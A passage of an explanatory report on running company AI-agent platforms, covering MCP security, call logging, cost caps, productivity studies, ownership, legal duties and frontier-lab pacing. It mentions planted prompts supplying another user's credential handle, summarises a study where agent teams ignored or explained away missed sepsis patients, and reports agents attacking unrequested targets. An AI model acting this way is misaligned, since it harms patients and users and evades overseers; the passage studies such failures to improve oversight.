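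Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP moves security enforcement from the protocol to companies' endpoints and developers. For example, the model passes the handles that replaced sessions as ordinary inputs, so hidden text could supply a handle that belongs to another user. The accounts server therefore has to check on every call that the handle belongs to the analyst.

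Checks on individual calls won't catch all two hundred wrong drafts from the nightly agent, because each draft looks reasonable. Limiting the number of drafts would contain most of the damage. If the agent has to stop after twenty until someone has compared a few with the original orders, the analyst will arrive to find twenty wrong drafts and the remaining invoices untouched.

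## Measuring use, cost and benefit

Even if the nightly agent stops after twenty drafts, the finance team needs to know what it did, what it cost and whether it saved anyone time. The gateway's log records the agent's actions and part of the cost, but not the model provider's charges. The company can measure the benefit only by comparing the agent's work with the same work done another way.

### What a call record contains

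DoorDash's gateway creates a structured record of every call. The table lists the fields that Kodwani and Vlasov describe, with examples of questions staff could answer from them.

| Fields | Security staff | Tool owners | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, tool, bundle, owning team | Which systems did the agent reach? | Which tools do people use? | Which team runs the tool? |
| User, agent, service, platform | Who asked for this change? | Whom would a new version affect? | Whose budget should pay? |
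| Authorisation result | Who keeps trying a forbidden tool? | Do legitimate users lack access? | |
| Status code, source of error, time taken at each stage | When did an attack start to cause failures? | Is the fault in the gateway or the tool? | How much did failed work cost? |
| Size of request and response | Did an agent download unusually large amounts? | Do results fill the model's context? | Which tools drive up token use? |
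| Cost, if the receiving system reports it | Has a stolen login run up charges? | Which operations are expensive? | What did the vendor charge? |

These fields record the size of a request but not its contents. They would show that the nightly agent called `draft_invoice_correction` at 3:12, but not that it entered order 7731. Pinterest's servers also log inputs and outputs, which makes mistakes easier to trace but creates a second copy of any sensitive data. The invented company could store the full inputs of calls that change records, but only the invoice number for calls that read them. DoorDash plans to offer redacted records for analysis and compliance.

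DoorDash's list also leaves out the model and its version. A company should have its harnesses supply both. Otherwise, if errors fell in March, nobody could tell whether the accounts team had improved its tool or the provider had released a better model.

### Who may read the records

The same log shows when the analyst starts work, how often her requests fail, and that she looked up the parental-leave policy twice last week. A manager could use it to judge her. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and that Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. Such rankings are intrusive, and they also distort the data, because employees can raise their scores by giving agents pointless work.

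Cloudflare can track each employee's AI model costs without recording email addresses in its gateway logs. When an employee sends a request to a model, a small program checks their login and replaces their email address with a random identifier. The model provider doesn't receive the email address either. The logs are not truly anonymous, because Cloudflare has a database that links identifiers to email addresses, and anyone who can read it can identify the users.

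Kodwani and Vlasov don't say who at DoorDash may read the call records or how long the company keeps them. The invented company could start with the following rules. The periods are only examples, and the legal duties covered in the next section may require different ones.

| Records | Who may read them | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals for groups of at least ten people | All staff | Three years |
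| Calls that only read data, under a random identifier | The platform team, and tool owners for their own tools | 90 days |
| The list that links identifiers to names | Security staff investigating a specific incident | 90 days after the person's last call |
| Calls that changed a record, with names and inputs | Auditors and the system's owner | As long as the changed record |

Line managers get only the totals. These need a minimum group size because a total for a team of two reveals almost as much as a name. The company should tell staff about these rules before it starts logging, and record every use of the list of names.

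### Attributing the cost of models

All of an organisation's requests to language models pass through a *model gateway*, just as all of its agents' tool calls pass through the tool gateway.

Uber's model gateway labels every request with a project, a user and a team, so the company can trace spending as it happens. According to Port, the gateway handles over 100 million requests a day for more than 800 projects. It also removes personal information and runs safety checks, all within 100 milliseconds, so that engineers have little reason to bypass it.

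At Cloudflare, the program that replaces email addresses also adds the provider's key to each request, so employees don't need keys on their laptops. Thakur and colleagues think they were right to route everything through this program from the start, because they could add per-user tracking later without changing anybody's settings.

Cloudflare's gateway handled 20.18 million requests and 241.37 billion tokens in thirty days, or about 12,000 tokens per request. Suppose that the finance team has checked the first drafts and now lets the nightly agent work through 200 invoices, with 20 requests for each. At an invented price of €1 per million tokens, the cost would be:

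```
200 × 20 × 12,000 = 48 million tokens = €48 a night
€48 × 30 = €1,440 a month
```

The €500 cap for the Automate level would stop the agent on the eleventh night. The team could ask for a higher cap, reduce the number of requests or use a cheaper model. Cloudflare's security agent processes over 7 billion tokens a day on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the company hosts itself. Cloudflare estimates that a mid-priced proprietary model would cost $2.4 million a year for the same work, and that its own service is 77% cheaper. The same reduction would cut the nightly agent's cost to about €330 a month. However, Cloudflare sells this service, and it still sends 91% of its requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The finance team should run its test cases on the cheaper model before switching.

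A company also has to decide which costs to pass on to individual teams. The finance team should pay for the nightly agent's tokens, since it decides how many invoices the agent examines. The company should probably pay for the tool gateway and the platform team centrally. If it charged for each call through the gateway, teams could save money by connecting their agents directly to the tools.

### Companies that overran or capped their budgets

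Rogelberg (2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. It had urged staff to use AI tools as much as possible and ranked its software engineers by usage. Uber then set a limit of $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers. Actual spending may be lower. Uber has probably changed the rule at some point, because Medisetty describes a single allowance for all interactive harnesses.

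In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. He credited better caching, a change to the default model, tests of new models' efficiency, and a display that shows engineers their hourly costs. He didn't say whether total use had risen. Spending can rise even when the price per token falls. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending therefore rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5).

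*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among other large companies that have set limits. Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and planned further cuts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). The $200 cap allows about $4,200 over 21 working days, nearly three times Uber's monthly limit for one tool.

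Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, cites a leaked memo under which the consultancy Accenture pays $29 a month centrally for each person's use of Claude and charges the rest to project budgets, with authorisation. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit and says the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. Whatever the exact terms, this structure has an advantage over a uniform cap because everybody can use the tools a little, and project teams that need more have to justify the expense to someone who knows what the work is worth. But slow authorisation would cause the same trouble as slow upgrades between access levels.

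### Adoption at Sierra and Cloudflare

persistent.info gives an unusually detailed account of how use of Sierra's gateway grew:

| Week | Services | Weekly users | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 person | A login and one test tool, which returned the user's identity |
| 2 | 6 | A few dozen people | Slack, GitHub, project tracking, business data and document search; a feedback channel for invited users |
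| 3 | 6 | 12% of the company | Customer tagging, then permission to launch to everyone |
| 4 | 12 | 54% | Extra tools to fill gaps in vendors' servers |
| 6 | 17 | 80% | Sales staff join; better email tools, with some requests met within hours |
| 8 | 24 | 84% | Tools for investigating faults in live systems; service accounts |
| 11 | 32 | 88% | Owners for individual services |
| 13 | 40 | 86% | Summaries in place of raw customer data |
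| Latest | 45 | 89% | Most code changes come from outside the core team |

Most of the growth came in the first six weeks. After that, Sierra added 28 services, but the share of employees using the gateway rose by only nine percentage points. The later services may still have helped existing users, which a count of users doesn't measure. Needs also differ between departments. For example, engineers were content to send plain-text emails, but sales staff wanted formatting.

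Another company may not match this speed just by copying the sequence, because Sierra's business is building AI agents and its staff were already asking for data access when the project began. The diary also doesn't compare departments with and without a given feature, so each step's contribution is unknown.

At Cloudflare, 3,683 of about 6,100 employees used AI coding tools, including 93% of the research and development staff. Thakur and colleagues say in one place that this count covers the last thirty days and in another that it covers 5 February to 15 April 2026. Somebody who tried a tool once in February would be counted only over the longer period.

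Over the same rollout, the four-week average of merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests) rose about 55%, from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700. The platform wasn't the only thing that changed in that time, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cloudflare also doesn't adjust the figures for staff numbers or the size of each merge request, or say how much of the code it later had to repair.

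### Pinterest's 7,000 hours

Pinterest tries to measure benefit directly. The owner of each tool estimates how many minutes one call saves, using informal feedback from users and a comparison with the old manual method. Pinterest multiplies each estimate by the number of calls and adds up the results. According to ByteByteGo, 844 people made 66,000 calls in a month and saved about 7,000 hours:

```
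7,000 hours × 60 = 420,000 minutes
420,000 ÷ 66,000 calls = about 6.4 minutes a call
7,000 ÷ 844 users = about 8.3 hours a user
```

Saving a working day per user each month is plausible, but the method can easily overstate the benefit. Correcting the invoice takes three calls, so at 6.4 minutes per call the estimated saving would be 19 minutes, on a task that might take the analyst 15 by hand. An agent stuck in a loop that requested the same invoice 300 times would appear to save 32 hours. The estimate also doesn't subtract the time people spend checking an agent's work, unless the tool's owner allowed for it.

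ZenML's *Building a Production Model Context Protocol (MCP) Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2026) notes that Pinterest presents the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate and doesn't report error rates or how often people reject an agent's proposals. The estimate is still useful for deciding which tools to improve first, as long as the owners all guess in roughly the same way, but it is too weak to justify a budget.

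The date of these figures is also doubtful. ByteByteGo and ZenML both give January 2025, but January 2026 is much more likely. ZenML dates Pinterest's own account to March 2026, and Anthropic released MCP only in late November 2024, so the earlier date would have left Pinterest about two months to build its servers, registry and deployment system and attract 844 users.

Timing a sample of whole tasks would be more reliable. The finance team could pick forty rejected invoices at random, give half to analysts with the agent and half to analysts without it, and include the manager's checking time in both totals.

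### From more code to finished software

The evidence is better for software development than for finance because version-control systems record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

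To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that a developer's own AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, mostly in early 2026, and may or may not have come from AI. Other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adoption, but they think these understate a gain that grows with use.

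The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the gain was expensive:

- Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over those months, so the cost of tokens per pull request rose roughly twelvefold.
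- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss unnoticed faults and code that had become harder to maintain. The company set no limit on token spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

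Pull requests are only a middle stage of software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared adopters of AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the increase shrank at each stage:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
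|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the output of each stage has to be combined with human effort at the next. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code can do little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it. With equal weights for code and review, chosen here for simplicity, the relationship would be:

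```
output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)
```

If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling review as well would double output. MIT Sloan concludes that the benefit depends on whether AI also relieves the later stages. If the nightly agent prepares 200 corrections and the manager has time to check 60, a better agent won't help the finance team until she has a faster way to check them.

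The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, so the share of extra code that reaches users could be higher or lower at a private company. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the link between AI use and more useful features for customers "is not there yet".

### Separating the platform from better models

Neither study measures the effect of an internal agent platform. He and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of new models, because the company's records didn't show which model each developer used, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last major release. They recommend studies across several companies, or rollouts that reach different groups at different times.

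An organisation can isolate the platform's effect by running identical tasks with and without the platform, using the same model each time. Uber has done this for one component, its *context graph*, which maps how the company's services, data and documents relate. Port reports large drops in tokens, steps and delays when agents could use the graph, but gives no figures. Such tests are cheap to repeat, but they don't measure whether employees finish more work.

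To measure what a central platform adds to the connections teams have already made for themselves, the invented company could introduce the platform to its finance teams in stages. It would choose at random which teams go first, because volunteers tend to differ from everybody else. In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. Both groups of teams would have the same models and upgrade them on the same day. The later group would keep its existing connections.

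Suppose the company counts corrections that a manager has approved and nobody has had to reverse within thirty days:

| Corrections per analyst per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the platform | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| Teams still waiting for it | 20 | 24 | +4 |

The waiting teams improved by four corrections without the platform, perhaps because of a better model or an easier month. The platform's effect is therefore 9 − 4 = 5 corrections. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given nine, almost twice the actual effect. This result applies to the models in the trial, and the company should repeat the comparison after a major upgrade, because a stronger model might use the platform's tools better or manage well enough without them.

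If a correction takes ten minutes by hand, five more a week are worth 50 minutes per analyst, or about 33 hours a week for forty analysts. The value of those hours has to cover the cost of the extra tokens, the managers' additional checking time and finance's share of the platform team.

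## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Suppose the trial succeeds and other finance teams ask for the nightly invoice agent. Before the analyst who built it can share it, someone has to decide whether it is fit to share. Someone also has to keep it working when the procurement system changes, and someone has to explain any harm it causes. If the company hasn't named these people in advance, it will probably discover during an incident that each team thought another was in charge.

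### Six decisions that need an owner

| Decision | Owner in the invoice example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the accounts system to agents | The manager who runs that system | She knows what data it holds and what a wrong entry would affect |
| Approve `draft_invoice_correction` | The same manager, after a security review | The tool writes to her system |
| Publish the nightly agent to other teams | The head of accounts payable | The agent will change how those teams handle rejected invoices |
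| Give the analyst the Draft level | The analyst's own manager | She knows what the job requires |
| Stop an agent | Anyone who uses or operates it can pause it, but only its owner can restart it | A needless pause costs much less than a late one |
| Answer for harm | The finance director | She controls the staff and budget needed to repair it |

The pause button has to work whatever the agent is doing, so it should disable the agent's service account or block its calls at the gateway rather than send the model a message asking it to stop.

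Even when the finance director is accountable within the company for harm an agent causes, the company is still responsible to people outside it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Inside the company, the head of accounts payable should answer for a wrong correction if the manager who approved it had only a minute for each draft and a screen that didn't show the original order. The manager may be blamed instead. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one with little control over the system.

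### Why whoever grants access shouldn't audit it

In an earlier example, an administrator let the analyst approve corrections during her manager's holiday, and nobody removed the right afterwards. Suppose the same administrator reviews everyone's access each quarter. She recognises the entry, remembers the good reason for it, and leaves it in place. An auditor from another department doesn't know the reason, so has to ask, and learns that the manager came back months ago.

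A dishonest administrator could also give herself access and then approve it in her own review, but she would need an accomplice if somebody else did the review.

The auditor should be able to read the access rules and the call records but change neither. The company should also copy the records to storage that the platform team can't edit, because an administrator who controls both the rules and the log could delete the evidence of what she did. An outside auditor will sometimes question access that is justified, and the administrator will have to spend a few minutes explaining it. In a company too small for an audit department, two departments can check each other.

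### How GitLab controls publishing

GitLab, which makes software for developers, lets anyone build a prompt, skill or agent and try it with a few colleagues. The tool needs an owner and a review before it becomes the shared version for a department or the company. GitLab's *Prompts are Process* justifies this rule by treating prompts as business processes. For example, a head of sales might want staff to ask new customers different questions. She can't change the questions with one edit if every salesperson has a private prompt for preparing calls. But if they all use one shared skill, its owner can edit it, and everyone gets the new questions the next time they run it.

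Who the owner is depends on how widely people will use the work:

| Scope | Example | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| One department | Preparing for sales calls | The department's executive, with an "AI Transformation Owner" in the department who maintains the shared version |
| One code repository | Applying the house style to GitLab's handbook | The repository's maintainers |
| The whole company | Summarising meetings | A suitable central department, or the Enterprise AI team until one takes over |

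Anyone who wants to share an agent has to say whose process it encodes, which scope it fits and whether the owner is ready to take it on. The instructions must also be stored where people can review changes and keep old versions. The owner has to want the department to work this way, and may turn down a good agent because it conflicts with other plans. The builder keeps the personal version but no longer controls the shared one, though they often continue to contribute to it.

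The analyst would take her prototype of the nightly agent to the head of accounts payable. If he adopted it, she would move its instructions out of her own account, and he would be responsible for later versions.

Software enforces only part of this rule. GitLab's *Governance posture* compares the settings of Claude and Glean, a workplace search and agent product. In both, administrators can let staff create things and share them with individual colleagues while blocking publication to the whole company. Glean can also limit an agent to one department and give that department its own moderator. Claude can't limit a skill to one department, so that boundary depends solely on the owner's decision about what becomes official. Repositories give the firmest control because the version-control system records each change and can hold it until a maintainer approves it.

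No setting can determine whether the head of sales wants her staff to work in a certain way. Sharing between individuals also leaves a gap, because the analyst could send her agent to forty colleagues one at a time, putting it into general use without anyone publishing it. An alert when an unpublished agent reaches ten users would catch this. The rule is well argued, but GitLab still lists checking its own Glean settings as an open task and neither page reports results, so outsiders cannot yet judge its effects.

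Some staff will see the review as bureaucracy, but GitLab argues that shared ownership is faster because one edit updates every user at once. That is also a good reason to keep the review, since a bad edit would spread just as quickly.

### Service owners at Sierra

Sierra began with much more concentrated ownership. Two engineers claimed the whole problem of connecting agents to data because, according to Sierra, coding agents have made individual engineers so productive that coordination takes more effort than writing the software. Sierra's engineers say they "grab the lock" when they claim an area and ask others to check with them before changing it.

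Sierra's core team later handed individual connections to the staff who understood each system, whom Sierra calls *service owners*. Workload was one reason. Another, according to persistent.info, was that the team's engineers didn't use some of the services themselves, so they could set up a connection but couldn't tell whether it worked properly from end to end. The week Sierra made this change, an enthusiastic user of Google Tasks had a coding agent add that service to the gateway, and wrote better instructions for its tools than the core team could have.

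By July, 33 people had contributed code, and the two engineers announced that they were "releasing the lock". Sierra had settled logins, audit and customer tagging centrally before it handed out the individual connections, so a service owner could make a clumsy tool without weakening those checks. This order probably matters, because if a company appoints owners before it has common rules, each owner may set different ones.

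### Responsibility within a team of agents

When several agents share a job, their combined work can go unchecked even if the organisation has named who is responsible. If one agent reads rejected invoices, another finds replacement orders and a third drafts the corrections, each can do its part correctly and the finished corrections may still not make sense.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost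 $4,000 and discharge $500.

No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 people, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost:

```
27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500
$144,500 ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient
```

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the standard team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about thirty times per model.

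With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

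Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, an effect seen in psychology experiments where bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often. When they found that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Companies usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that meant no agent dealt with the overall result.

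The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over the standard team on the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement | Remaining after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
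| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight coding agents was the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the role helped by getting an agent to test and repair the program. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Using both was the most reliable option on the two software tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap in the news task.

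Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either.

In ten further scenarios, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent. But all five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, and a Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility was clearly linked to the gap only for Opus 4.7. The sepsis score also rises when a team treats more patients, so a team that improved on safety usually did worse on cost.

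For the invoice agents, the company could name one agent to compare finished corrections with the original orders. It could have read access to all three agents' work and the power to halt the batch. Letting it change anything, as in the study, would conflict with keeping each agent's permissions small. Nobody has tested this more limited version, and requiring coding agents to pass concerns to the project manager didn't close the gap, so the company should test the limited version before relying on it. The head of accounts payable would still be responsible for the result.

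### Legal duties that apply now

Most of the law that governs an invoice agent predates AI agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the call records as well as the details of self-employed suppliers. It still covers the analyst's records if the company replaces her name with a random identifier, because the company keeps the list that links the two. The company needs a lawful reason to hold the records, must tell staff about them, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must assess that risk before the monitoring starts. A leak of a supplier's personal details can also start a 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator, so someone must be available at weekends to decide whether to notify.

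The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Correcting an order number rarely has such effects, but rejecting a job applicant does. The rule still applies if a manager approves every decision without reading it, because regulators expect the reviewer to have real influence over the result.

Rules on consulting employees vary more by country. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a right to approve or reject the use of technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. The company would need an agreement there before logging each person's tool calls, even if it meant to use the log only for security.

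Financial rules can apply outside banks. US-listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and an agent that drafts changes to invoices is part of those controls. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025. Their boards are responsible for technology risk, and the firms must keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents quickly. A bank's register would probably have to include its contracts with its model provider and any vendor that hosts a tool server.

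The EU AI Act is the main law written for AI itself. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a *deployer*, and one that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name a *provider*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates in July, so many older compliance guides are wrong. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new timetable:

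| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, and measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
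| Duties for high-risk systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still obliges companies to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, though they needn't guarantee any particular level of literacy. The practice exercise for the Draft level would be a reasonable measure. Cooley, a law firm, nonetheless describes the training duty as having shifted towards the Commission and national governments.

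The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act does not list correcting invoices as a high-risk use. If it emails suppliers by itself, though, the recipients should know that they are dealing with AI. An agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter would be high-risk, as would one that uses call records to evaluate employees. From December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of a high-risk system must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people about decisions made with its help. Before using such a system, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm.

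If the recruiter uses an easy form to build the ranking agent herself, the company may become its provider and take on heavier duties, including technical documentation. The same can happen if staff turn a general product into a high-risk system. Under the amended text, the original vendor doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out that use. The registry should therefore require a stated purpose for each agent, and send any agent involving hiring, credit or staff performance to the legal team before publication.

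### Official advice

Governments have also published voluntary guidance on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. NIST's February document on agent identity, discussed earlier, sets no requirements. National cyber agencies advised companies in 2026 to introduce agents gradually and give them no more access than they need.

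Government advice that isn't legally binding can still matter in a dispute. If a nightly agent with administrator rights deletes a supplier's records, the supplier's lawyer may ask why the company ignored its own government's warnings. The company should list legal duties separately from recommendations, because staff who think every recommendation is law will waste effort on minor ones and may then treat a legal deadline as optional.

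### The power of the platform team

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. A company can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular line of code, so he wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can reach and do would sit outside the model. Every meaningful action would leave a record that nobody can alter, no model would verify its own work, and an authorised person could stop any model mid-task.

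He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that this can leave an opaque model inside an opaque harness, monitored by another opaque model. For the invoice, an automatic checker might catch a bad email, but the limit on the supplier's bank details should be enforced by ordinary code.

The comparison with employees is limited because fear of losing their jobs or going to prison keeps most people honest. An agent faces neither penalty, and it can run as a thousand copies that all make the same mistake. Nadella's advice also suits Microsoft's business, since the company sells both AI agents and software for controlling them. The engineering argument is still sound, because it relies on the old security principle that a program mustn't be able to change its own permissions.

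But someone has to run the controls outside the model, and in most companies that is the platform team. It can stop every agent in finance from reading contracts by changing one rule. It can also choose which vendors' models staff may use and which department's request to handle first. At GitLab, the central AI team makes decisions about platforms and tools, not the departments. Central control makes sense for a login system, but refusing to connect a tool can keep a department from getting its work done.

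Shared instructions also give executives more power. Without them, a head of sales has to persuade managers to adopt a new method, and some of them would object. If she can change every salesperson's agent overnight, she may never hear those objections. GitLab lets staff edit what the agent produces, so they can still use some of their own judgement, but only if they have time.

The invented company could restrain its platform team without slowing it much:

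- Two people must approve any change to rules that affect more than one department.
- The team gives a written reason when it refuses a tool or removes one.
- A department can appeal to a small group that includes finance, legal and staff representatives. The platform team explains its decision to the group but has no vote.
- The platform team's own agents follow the same rules as everyone else's, and auditors check its access first.

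In an emergency, one engineer should still be able to block a tool immediately and get the second approval within a day. A senior director can also use an appeal group to push through an unsafe tool, so the group should be able to overrule the team's priorities but not its finding that a tool has a security flaw.

### Unreleased models inside AI laboratories

A company that develops one of the strongest models may also run the platform, write the safety tests and decide when staff can use the model. Employees can work with a new model before any customer sees it. If it misbehaves, or helps to produce a more dangerous successor, people outside the company may bear much of the harm despite having no say in the decision.

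In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes the two developments that changed Amodei's mind. AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, were helping to build the next generation, and a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

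In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

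The wait covers only research aimed at more capable models, so it doesn't prevent staff from using a new model for other work. Anthropic can also end it whenever it likes. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far each would delay two milestones, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress:

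| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the shorter wait partly as practice for longer ones, but thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years and an international agreement.

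Delay alone doesn't let outsiders see what is happening inside a laboratory. Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September, in a passage that Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei would also have companies assess a model's risks each time they start using it internally, and let the government block such use if the danger to the public is unacceptable. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover internal use before release.

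The objections have some force. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model is someone a spy could bribe or deceive. Evaluators who depend on a company for their access may soften their criticism to keep it. Officials could block a model for political reasons, which is why Amodei wants a defined procedure. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so immature, but supports giving officials the power to block models because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own profits.

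That argument is persuasive for the laboratories, since the people exposed to the danger can't inspect it themselves. Evaluators can work on the laboratory's premises and equipment to manage security, and a rule that the laboratory can't veto their findings would protect their independence better than goodwill. An ordinary company with an invoice agent doesn't need resident inspectors, because its financial auditors already visit every year. They could pick thirty of the agent's corrections and ask who approved each one.
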